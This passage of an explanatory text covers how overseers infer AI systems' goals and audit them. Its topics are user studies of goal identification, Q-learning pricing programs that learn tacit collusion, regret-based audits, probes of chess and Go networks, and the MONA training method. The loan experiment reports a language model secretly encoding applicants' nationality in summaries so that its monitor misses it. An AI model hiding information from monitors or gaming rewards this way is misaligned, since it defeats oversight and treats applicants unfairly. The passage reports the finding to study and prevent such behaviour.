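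Weaker assumptions about the system lower the bounds. If its predictions about training may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system may be pursuing a stand-in for recovery that is present in at least 90% of recoveries, they are −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between recovery and what the system pursues, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value, and behaviour carries no information about the decision.

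Grounding is a demanding assumption in self-play because the system must predict the results of decisions it rarely makes. These predictions can fail badly, as when KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring.

The same method cannot establish whether a system believes its decisions are fair, at least under one definition. That definition calls a decision fair to a person if the system expects the same result as it would if that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is consistent both with a system that believes its decisions are fair in this sense and with one that believes they are far from fair.

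### How well people identify a program's goal

Overseers often rely on people who watch a system or read an explanation of its choices. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with the video game Ms. Pacman, in which a character eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Special pills let the character eat the ghosts for a short time. They trained four programs, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible.

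They then recruited 100 people online. Each person saw 16 game situations, four with each type of explanation, and had to pick the program's goal from the list of four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of what the program did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| The rewards the program expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
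| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| An image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The video was the only explanation that did clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The expected rewards helped mainly with the program that tried to lose a life. Its rewards were the only negative ones, so people could identify it from the minus sign without understanding its play.

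The videos also misled people. When the program had been trained to lose a life, people named the right goal in 45 of 100 answers but chose surviving or eating ghosts in 49. In those 49, they attributed to the program a goal that a sensible player might have, much as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When the explanation was a sentence about the next action, those who felt very confident were correct only 20.8% of the time. People also rated their understanding of this explanation almost as highly as their understanding of the video (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), although they did far worse with it. An overseer should therefore test reviewers on programs whose goals are known, instead of asking them whether an explanation was helpful.

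The participants were members of the public who typically spent 14 minutes on the survey, and some found the instructions confusing. Experts might do better. But the participants had a list of four goals that included the right one, which an overseer of a real system does not have.

### Goals that observers add

In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched a simple program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice, and described in their own words what they thought was going on. They inferred that the program wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

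Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so a program whose only goal is to reach the exit will also avoid holes. This makes it understandable to infer that avoiding holes is itself a goal. To tell the two goals apart, a tester could make the holes harmless and let the program continue learning. A program whose only goal was the exit would start to cross the holes whenever that was quicker. The test would not work on a frozen policy, which might keep avoiding the holes because training had led it to.

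The researchers then showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medicine across a table, and collected 816 written responses. The participants again mentioned goals such as speed, accuracy and safety. In this study, however, the researchers had told them the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand, so the results show how readily people add to a goal they already know, rather than how well they can discover one.

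In their interviews, Hilpert and colleagues asked what was going on in the program's "brain", and they acknowledge that such wording could lead people to describe the program in human terms. A reviewer's form should put questions about what the system did and what it is likely to do next before questions about what it wants.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a more formal approach for investigations after an accident, with numerical measures of how much a system influenced an event and how strongly its behaviour suggests that it intended to cause that event.

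### Showing reviewers selected moments

Reviewers cannot watch millions of games, so they need a selection. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir addressed this in 2018 with strategy summaries, short collections of the moments in which the system's choice matters most. They measured importance by the difference between the system's value estimates for its best and worst available actions. For example, if a driving policy's value estimates are 0.90 for the best action and 0.15 for the worst, the moment goes into the summary, but it would be unimportant if the worst action were estimated at 0.88.

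This saves reviewers from watching hours of empty road, but it relies on the system's own estimates. A summary of KataGo's games might leave out the decisive mistake in a ring attack, because KataGo's value estimate still shows an almost certain win at that point. The overseer should add moments chosen in other ways, such as the moves before a sudden fall in the value estimate, situations named in the specification, and a random sample.

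Choosing examples of behaviour well does not guarantee good judgement either. Towers and colleagues discuss an earlier study that gave people strategy summaries and a breakdown of the rewards, then asked them which of two programs they preferred. Participants were again highly confident but did poorly.

One safeguard is for the overseer to stop a recording just before the likely goals would lead to different actions, and ask each reviewer to commit to a written prediction of what the system will do next. A reviewer who believes that a Go program's goal is to score points would have to predict that it will take the extra seven points in a game it has already won.

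## Auditing self-taught pricing algorithms from their records

Firms use pricing algorithms to make money, so an overseer doesn't have to infer the goal from the system's behaviour. The overseer is usually a competition authority, which has to judge how a seller made its profit, often without access to the program or the seller's true costs.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea of algorithmic collusion to around 2015. The worry is that independent pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to and without exchanging messages. In this literature, prices are competitive when no seller could earn more in the current period by changing only its own price.

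### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

In an invented example, two shops can each charge €8 or €10. If both charge €10, each earns €300 a day, and if both charge €8, each earns €220. If one shop cuts to €8 while its rival stays at €10, the shop that cuts earns €360 that day. A shop that looks only at today's profit will therefore cut its price.

Now suppose the rival charges €10 if both shops charged the same price the day before, and €8 otherwise. A shop that follows the same rule but cuts its price once gains €60 on the first day and loses €80 on the second, when both charge €8. On the third day both return to €10. The cut is unprofitable unless the shop values tomorrow's profit much less than today's.

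A program can learn such a rule by trial and error. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate *Q* of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, where the situation might be the prices that both sellers charged last time. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. It then updates the entry it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

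The learning rate *α* sets how quickly the program replaces old estimates, and the discount factor *δ* sets how much weight it gives future profit. If a random price cut leads to low prices in the next period, the estimate for cutting falls. Each program only has to observe its rival's prices.

### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It describes simulations of two sellers with equal costs, each using a copy of the same Q-learning program. The programs chose among 15 prices, ranging from below the competitive price to above the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each program kept only the last pair of prices in memory, so its table covered 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 entries.

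The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, which took 850,000 periods on average at the middle of the range of settings. To measure the result, the researchers used the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where *π* is the average profit per seller, *πᴺ* the competitive profit and *πᴹ* the monopoly profit. A gain of 0% is fully competitive and 100% is a perfect cartel. Across all the settings for learning and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. The table shows how it changed with the market at one representative setting.

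| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two sellers who care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row supports the researchers' explanation, because the threat of low prices tomorrow should not deter a seller who hardly values tomorrow's profit. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit.

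To test the explanation, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let both programs set prices as they had learned to. The other program responded by cutting its own price, in one common case from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and in more than 95% of cases the program that cut first ended up worse off.

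### Objections to the experiment's realism

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, object that Q-learning takes too long to reach such strategies to be useful to a firm. 850,000 periods would take 97 years at one price an hour, and more than a year and a half even at one price a minute. They also point out that the simulated sellers use the same algorithm, start at the same moment and choose from the same prices, although a seller could do better with another pricing rule. They think this much synchronisation suggests that real firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to achieve it.

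Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue. They chose programs that learn slowly by design, but report that prices begin to rise long before a session ends. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite newer experiments in which programs reached high prices much sooner because they started from pre-trained policies. Sellers who buy the same pre-trained software from one vendor might therefore meet several of the conditions without talking to each other.

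Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found that pricing programs can also learn collusive strategies when they take turns setting prices rather than setting them simultaneously, at least if they have few prices to choose from.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose substantially in two-firm markets after both firms switched to algorithmic pricing. The rise fits the simulations, but it can't by itself show that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

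### Why neither the goal nor the price settles the matter

In the two-shop example, a program that cuts to €8 against a rival that never reacts and one that stays at €10 against a rival that would respond by cutting its own price tomorrow may both be maximising profit. In about half of Calvano's sessions at the representative setting, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's, so neither could have earned more by changing only its own strategy. The authority therefore needs a specification that limits how sellers may pursue profit, just as a driving policy needs limits on how it may reach its destination.

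A high price can have causes other than collusion. The seller may have high costs, or demand may be strong, as it is on weekdays for hotels in a business district. The algorithm may also have learned poorly. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, which raises prices, and they restricted it more when they had no memory and so could not have punished a rival. This suggests that the high prices came from a failure to learn.

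According to Calvano and colleagues, economists hold that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile for sellers to keep prices high. An authority that can query the sellers' programs could look for such a scheme directly. In a preliminary draft, *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose freezing the programs and mapping which prices follow which. In their simulations, the profit gain was strongly correlated with some features of the map, such as how many situations lead directly to the prices where the programs settle.

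### The records and the formula

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't require access to the program. They doubt that an authority would learn much from reading the code of a neural network. They also doubt that laboratory tests can cover the situations an algorithm meets in use, and warn that a firm could hide its conduct from testers, as Volkswagen did with its emissions. Their audit uses records from actual sales. In each period, the seller stores:

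- the probability with which its algorithm could have chosen each price
- the price it actually posted
- the quantity it sold at that price.

The audit treats a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the best it could have charged, given what its rivals were charging at the time. Calibrated regret measures how far the seller fell short. Let *pₜ* be the price in period *t*, *xₜ(p)* the quantity the seller would have sold at price *p*, and *c* its cost per unit, so that its profit is uₜ(p) = (p − c) xₜ(p). Over *T* periods,

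calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here *σ* is a replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged €10, charge €8 instead". The formula uses the one that would have earned the most out of all such rules.

The formula holds the rivals' prices in each period fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation that a price cut would have provoked later. A seller that kept its price high to avoid retaliation therefore has high regret, even if its strategy maximised its long-run profit. The audit uses this regret to distinguish collusive from competitive conduct when both serve the same goal.

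### Two prices and four periods

Suppose a seller can charge €8 or €10, each unit costs it €4, and its rival always charges €10. All the figures below are invented.

| Period | Price posted | Units sold at €8 | Units sold at €10 | Profit at €8 | Profit at €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | 90 | 50 | €360 | €300 |
| 2 | €10 | 80 | 50 | €320 | €300 |
| 3 | €8 | 90 | 50 | €360 | €300 |
| 4 | €10 | 100 | 50 | €400 | €300 |

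With two prices there are only four replacement rules:

| Rule | Average gain per period |
|---|---|
| Keep both prices | €0 |
| Charge €8 instead of €10 | €45 |
| Charge €10 instead of €8 | −€15 |
| Swap the two prices | €30 |

The best rule would have added €60, €20 and €100 in periods 1, 2 and 4, for a total of €180. The calibrated regret is therefore €45 per period, about 14% of the €315 the seller earned on average.

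A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example that shows why this is too lenient. One seller can recognise customers who would only pay a low price. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so the seller passes the simpler test. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

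### Estimating the missing sales

The records contain only the sales at the price the seller posted, so the authority can't see the full table. It can estimate the rest if the algorithm chooses its prices partly at random. For each period, the authority divides the quantity sold by the probability that the algorithm would choose the posted price, and enters zero for every other price.

Suppose the algorithm chose €10 with a probability of 75% and €8 with a probability of 25% in every period. In period 3, the estimate for €8 is 90 / 0.25 = 360 units, and in the other periods it is zero. The average is 90 units, which is correct. The average for €10 is also correct, at 50 units, so the estimated regret is again €45.

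These estimates are exact only because of the numbers chosen. The algorithm had a 32% chance of never posting €8 in four periods, in which case the estimated sales at that price would have been zero. The method is right on average, but it needs many periods to be reliable.

### The verdict

The authority sets a target *r* for the regret and adds an error margin to its estimate. The seller passes if the sum is at most 2*r*. With a target of €20, the limit is €40, so the seller in the example fails even without the margin.

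If the algorithm gives every price a probability of at least *q* in each period, the margin is at most

k p̄ (1/q + 1) √(2 ln(2k²/a) / T)

where *k* is the number of prices, *p̄* the highest price and *a* the accepted chance of error. The formula measures sales as a share of the largest possible quantity. If that is 100 units and *a* is 5%, the margin after four periods is about €15,900. Reducing it to €20 would take 2.5 million periods, or nearly five years at one price a minute.

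An honest seller with too few records therefore also fails. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they want each seller to supply evidence that it is competing. A seller can make its algorithm easier to audit by occasionally choosing a price at random, but this costs some profit. An algorithm that is merely bad at setting prices also fails, which the researchers accept because good pricing algorithms are widely available.

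### What the 2025 refinement changes

The original audit requires the algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen in every period. A seller may have harmless reasons to exclude some prices, such as preferring €2.99 to €3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the records.

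For a price the seller never posts, the new method assumes the sales that would make the seller look worst. Raising a price should not increase sales, so the method assumes the seller would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it used. If the seller used no lower price, the method assumes the largest possible quantity.

Suppose a seller with a unit cost of €4 always charges €8 and sells 90 units, but could also have charged €9. The method assumes that it would still have sold 90 units at €9. The seller would then have earned €450 instead of €360, so its pessimistic regret is €90. It may have been right that €9 would drive customers away, but it has no records to prove it. The seller no longer has to try every price, but it may still have to try those that would look profitable under this assumption.

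The audit also assesses only what happened, so a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one can pass if the competitive one runs.

### When the authority does not know the costs

Both versions of the audit let the authority work with a range of possible costs. It calculates the regret for each cost in the range and uses the lowest result, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt. In the four-period example, this matters a great deal:

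| Assumed cost per unit | Calibrated regret per period |
|---|---|
| €4.00 (the true cost) | €45 |
| €5.00 | €15 |
| €5.50 | €0 |

A higher cost makes the extra sales at €8 less profitable, so charging €10 looks more reasonable. If the same pattern continued for 2.5 million periods, the margin would be €20. The seller would then fail the audit at its true cost, with a total of €65, but pass at an assumed cost of €5, with a total of €35.

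Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 priced against each other for a million periods. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, an authority that considered 0.30 plausible would miss the high prices, even though both programs had used their true costs.

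The comparison leaves out the error margin. These sellers chose among 19 prices and explored in only 1% of periods, so the formula gives a margin of about 150, while profit per period is always below 1. Under the full rule, the seller would fail at any assumed cost, but so would a competitive seller with similar records. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a lot of data and suits online markets with very frequent sales.

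They recommend that the authority investigate what costs are reasonable in the market before running the audit. Vendors of pricing software could also record the costs their customers enter.

### High prices among sellers who pass

If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by systematically replacing one of its prices with another. Prices can still be high. In the 2025 simulation, the first seller's competitive price of 0.50 was five times its cost, because it had only one rival and their products differed.

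The guarantee also fails if only one seller passes the audit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in 2024 that a seller whose algorithm has vanishing calibrated regret can still end up with high prices if its rival manipulates it. Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would have high regret and fail its own audit, but this helps only if the authority audits every seller in the market.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, describe a different gap, in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders each choose a bid that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the average winning bid is 2/3. If they always make the same bid, it is 1/2, although each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. Bidders that use the same language model might bid alike without any contact.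 In an experiment with 20 models, the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of 0.053 between two agents built on the same model and almost no correlation between agents built on different models.

Calibrated regret may not expose this either. Honest bids also vary in ways the auditor can't explain, which produces some regret. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, coordinated bidders had no more regret than honest ones, so a threshold that passed the honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. The researchers have not proved this in general, and it depends on the unexplained variation being genuine error.

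### The law on pricing algorithms

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US federal law against collusion. According to Hartline and colleagues, recent court decisions require an agreement between sellers for a violation. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel high prices alone are not enough. One judge asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices. A possible answer, based on the audit, is to order the firm to keep its calibrated regret low.

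Governments have mostly targeted shared software and shared information. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. San Francisco banned such software that year. According to Hartline and colleagues, laws that California and New York passed in 2025 try to suppress implicit communication between algorithms.

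They argue that this approach is misguided because algorithms that learn to respond well to one another inevitably generate useful information about each other. Their proof covers a broad class of learning algorithms but relies on specially constructed games. Some algorithms in that class reach ordinary competitive equilibria in standard models of price competition, so the proof doesn't show that such a law would do harm in every market.

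Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. EU courts have long accepted that a firm may independently adapt to its competitors' conduct. The article is therefore difficult to apply to algorithms that reach high prices without contact between their owners.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends that regulators require pricing algorithms to have vanishing calibrated regret. Two of the audit's designers still described it as a proposal in July 2026, so competition authorities are probably not using it yet.

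## What to do when behaviour does not settle the question

Even complete sales records may not show whether a seller's high prices come from collusion or from high costs. An overseer who is still in doubt can have researchers examine the system's internals, or can require training in which the system learns only steps that people approve. Researchers can examine a finished system, but the restriction on training has to apply from the start, so a finished system would have to be trained again.

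### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

When a network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that uses one layer's activations to predict something people can already measure, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. If the probe predicts well in positions researchers did not use to fit it, the layer carries that information in a form that is easy to extract.

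McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes to the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's chess network, each with 16,384 activations. They took some concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8 and programmed another 116 themselves, such as forks and pins. For a concept with a numerical score, they used 100,000 positions from human games to fit

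prediction = w · z + b

Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* gives each one a weight, and *b* is a constant. The researchers penalised the weights so that the probe would use few activations. A more complicated probe might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the network.

They scored each probe by *r*², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average score. Suppose Stockfish gives four positions scores of −2, 0, 1 and 5, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 2 and 3. The probe's squared errors total 6, while guessing the average of 1 every time gives 26, so *r*² is 1 − 6/26, or 0.77.

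The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an *r*² above 0.75 about halfway through the network, in versions trained for at least 64,000 of the million steps. AlphaZero had therefore learned by itself something close to a formula that people designed. As a check, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw board and to random targets. For many concepts, the activations gave better predictions than the raw board did, so the network's computation accounted for some of the probes' accuracy.

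In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out the rest of a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network has to account for some of what comes next.

McGrath and colleagues point out that a successful probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany a concept, so success does not show that the network uses the concept. Failure is also ambiguous. Their probes did badly on many concepts involving pawns, possibly because a probe limited to a few activations can't gather information spread over many squares.

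These results would not have changed an overseer's verdict on AlphaZero as a chess player, because that verdict depends on its games. For the Tartu driving policy, a probe could show whether the network registers stop lines, but hiding those lines had made almost no difference to the policy's behaviour. A successful probe would therefore have shown that the network carried information it hardly used, and the overseer would still have had to reject any claim that the cars obeyed the lines.

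### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations and found candidates by mathematical optimisation. They kept those that another network could learn and that human games did not contain.

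The researchers then chose positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four leading grandmasters as puzzles. The players first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved. The study was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

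The result partly answers Bratko's complaint that AlphaZero's knowledge stayed hidden, because these players improved. But they learned from examples, and AlphaZero still produced no explicit statement of what it had learned.

Such lessons could change a reviewer's opinion of a single strange move, because a grandmaster who has studied similar positions may recognise a plan where others see a blunder. They probably wouldn't change the overseer's verdict on the whole program, because the researchers selected concepts for being new and learnable, and a mistaken habit can also be new and learnable.

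### Look-ahead without a tree search

A program may still plan after someone switches off its tree search. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program built much like AlphaZero. They studied its policy network on its own, which proposes a move without any search. It could choose good moves by recognising familiar patterns, or it could have learned to work out what happens next.

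The researchers chose tactical puzzles with a single best line that is hard to find without considering later moves. They used activation patching, which tests whether the network uses a piece of information. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original and measured how far the network's preference for the correct move fell.

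Copying the activations had an unusually large effect on the network's move when they came from squares where a piece would land later in the winning line. Removing a single connection that carried information between such squares also had a large effect. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in these puzzles. The first two results make this stronger evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the information affects the move.

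Later work extends the finding and limits what an overseer can conclude from it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the network's middle layers favour the right move but its final output does not. The look-ahead still operates in these puzzles, but other learned preferences override it.

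None of this affects the verdict on a chess program, because chess programs are allowed to look ahead. It would matter if an overseer had approved a system on the grounds that it could not plan. For example, a developer might argue that a pricing program without a search cannot anticipate a rival's retaliation. Leela shows that this argument is unsafe. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows that it is also unsafe to assume a network will act on an algorithm it contains, so a safety check inside the network gives little assurance if later layers can override it.

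### Examining KataGo's ring losses

KataGo's losses to ring attacks gave overseers more reason for doubt than anything in the chess programs' play. Its activations might help locate the fault. A tester could train a probe on ordinary positions to predict from these activations whether a group of stones will survive, and then apply it to rings.

If the probe gave the right answer for rings at some layer, the network would have the information and lose it in later layers, as Leela does in the forgotten puzzles. If the probe was right about ordinary groups and wrong about rings, that would fit Wu's suggestion that the network computes safety by a local rule. The same result could also mean that the probe had learned a stand-in for safety that works only in ordinary positions. To check, the tester would fit a second probe using some rings and try it on rings of other sizes.

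Before running another long search for adversaries, a developer could check whether the repaired network represents new rings in the same way as familiar ones. This could save work on the repair, since earlier repairs failed against new kinds of ring.

A probe of KataGo's internals would probably not have changed the verdict in 2022. A tester has to suspect that rings of stones are a weakness before collecting ring positions for a probe, whereas the adversary found the weakness without that hint. After the attack, the lost games were already enough reason not to rely on KataGo against a determined opponent.

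### A wrong goal or a wrong map

Internals might be more useful when a system fails and nobody knows whether its goal or its understanding of the situation is at fault. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, and could see the whole grid. The grids ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and in layout from open space to a dense maze.

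The researchers first examined the model's behaviour. It chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

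The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of every square from the model's activations. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% of squares on 11×11 grids, but a small neural network reached 75.7%. The resulting maps usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to check whether the model's mistakes fit its apparent beliefs about the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a failure to pursue the goal, explain a substantial share of the mistakes.

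That figure needs a baseline. In an open grid, up to two of the four directions can be optimal, so a random move would fit a random map up to half the time. The share was 88.4% in nearly open grids, well above that level, but 37.4% in the densest mazes.

The comparison across all moves is less favourable to their explanation. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. If the model had acted on the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit that map better than the real grid. The researchers suggest that reducing a blurry position to a single square caused the difference, and the fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, so the fit would have improved for almost any agent.

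The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by altering its activations. Altering a single layer at the points they had probed had no effect. The method worked only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. The study therefore leaves open whether the model uses the information the probe found.

An overseer would have reached the same verdict without the probes, because the model's moves were unreliable in dense mazes whatever the cause. The probes could affect the choice of repair, since a faulty map needs different training from a faulty goal. The most useful warning about the goal was the model's attraction to a useless key, which was visible in its behaviour.

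### Knowing everything a Go program knows

All these studies recover fragments of what a network has learned. In 2021 an AI safety researcher set the much more ambitious challenge of knowing everything that the best available Go program has learned about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copied its moves. They could also write a new program that played the same way without copying the old one's weights.

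Some of those who replied thought this was impossible. Much of a program's skill might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features, and there may be no shorter way to state the weights. Chess endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with a few pieces, raise a similar difficulty. A person can understand how a computer builds them without being able to play perfectly from those positions.

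Others thought the challenge was ill-defined. A game from training may leave only a tiny change to one weight in the network, and it is unclear what it would mean for a person to know that. One proposed definition of such knowledge was the ability to predict every move, but anyone can do that by running a second copy of the program. The challenger replied that finding a satisfactory definition was part of the task. A more modest version of the challenge would be to build a system that correctly answers any question about how the program evaluates a position.

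Both objections are reasonable, but neither prevents an overseer from reaching a verdict. A Go club that wants to review games with KataGo needs to know whether the program misjudges positions that the club's members reach. A city that licenses a driving policy needs to know whether the policy stops for pedestrians. Each question is clear, and a person can answer it while understanding almost nothing else about the network.

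The modest version would help most with questions that testers cannot safely or easily answer by experiment. Even then, the overseer would have to check the answers against behaviour, because an explanation that sounds right may still be wrong.

### Rewarding only steps that people approve

The other course avoids having to explain strategies that nobody understands, by not training the system to find them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that gives the highest value of

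r(s, a) + expected later rewards

The second term is how a system learns to prepare for something many steps away. It also lets the system learn a plan whose early steps look harmless and whose later steps collect reward in a way nobody wanted. MONA removes that term and favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

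The system can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful. If a plan makes no sense to the overseer, its early steps get no extra approval, and the reward at the end does not reinforce them. Training therefore creates no incentive to learn the plan, even if nobody would have recognised it as harmful.

The Tartu cars that drove round the red line are a suitable case for MONA. Steering into the oncoming lane brought no reward until the car reached its next waypoint, and ordinary training credits the steering with that later reward. MONA would credit the steering only with its immediate reward and whatever approval it gets from someone who sees the car entering the wrong lane.

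### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. A second model read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

The researchers built the data to create an incentive to use nationality. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them, since it was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A model could score perfectly only by secretly encoding nationality in the summary. The table shows the incentive at the first step, with a correct decision scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0, assuming that the monitor misses the code.

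| Summary | Penalty now | Expected reward for the later decision | What ordinary training counts | What MONA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves nationality out | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hides it in a code | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With ordinary training, the model learned the code and described the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary praised her very low debt, and when she was English, it warned that she had very little money to spare. Penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

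The model trained with MONA received equally small penalties and scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. To check that the code caused the difference, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. Both methods used the same rewards and monitor, so the shorter horizon accounts for the difference.

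In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model with ordinary training still hid it, and the researchers think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a later reward can teach a model to use a code, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused it to do so.

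### Who gives the approval

The result depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the outcome of that decision as the approval. The code reappeared because summaries that hinted at nationality led the frozen model to better-scoring decisions.

A strict overseer would approve a step only if they could finish the plan themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to approve steps the overseer can see are useful, even if the system has to carry out the rest. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on results. But people betting on the loan decisions might notice the hidden code, predict a high score and say nothing about how the model would get it.

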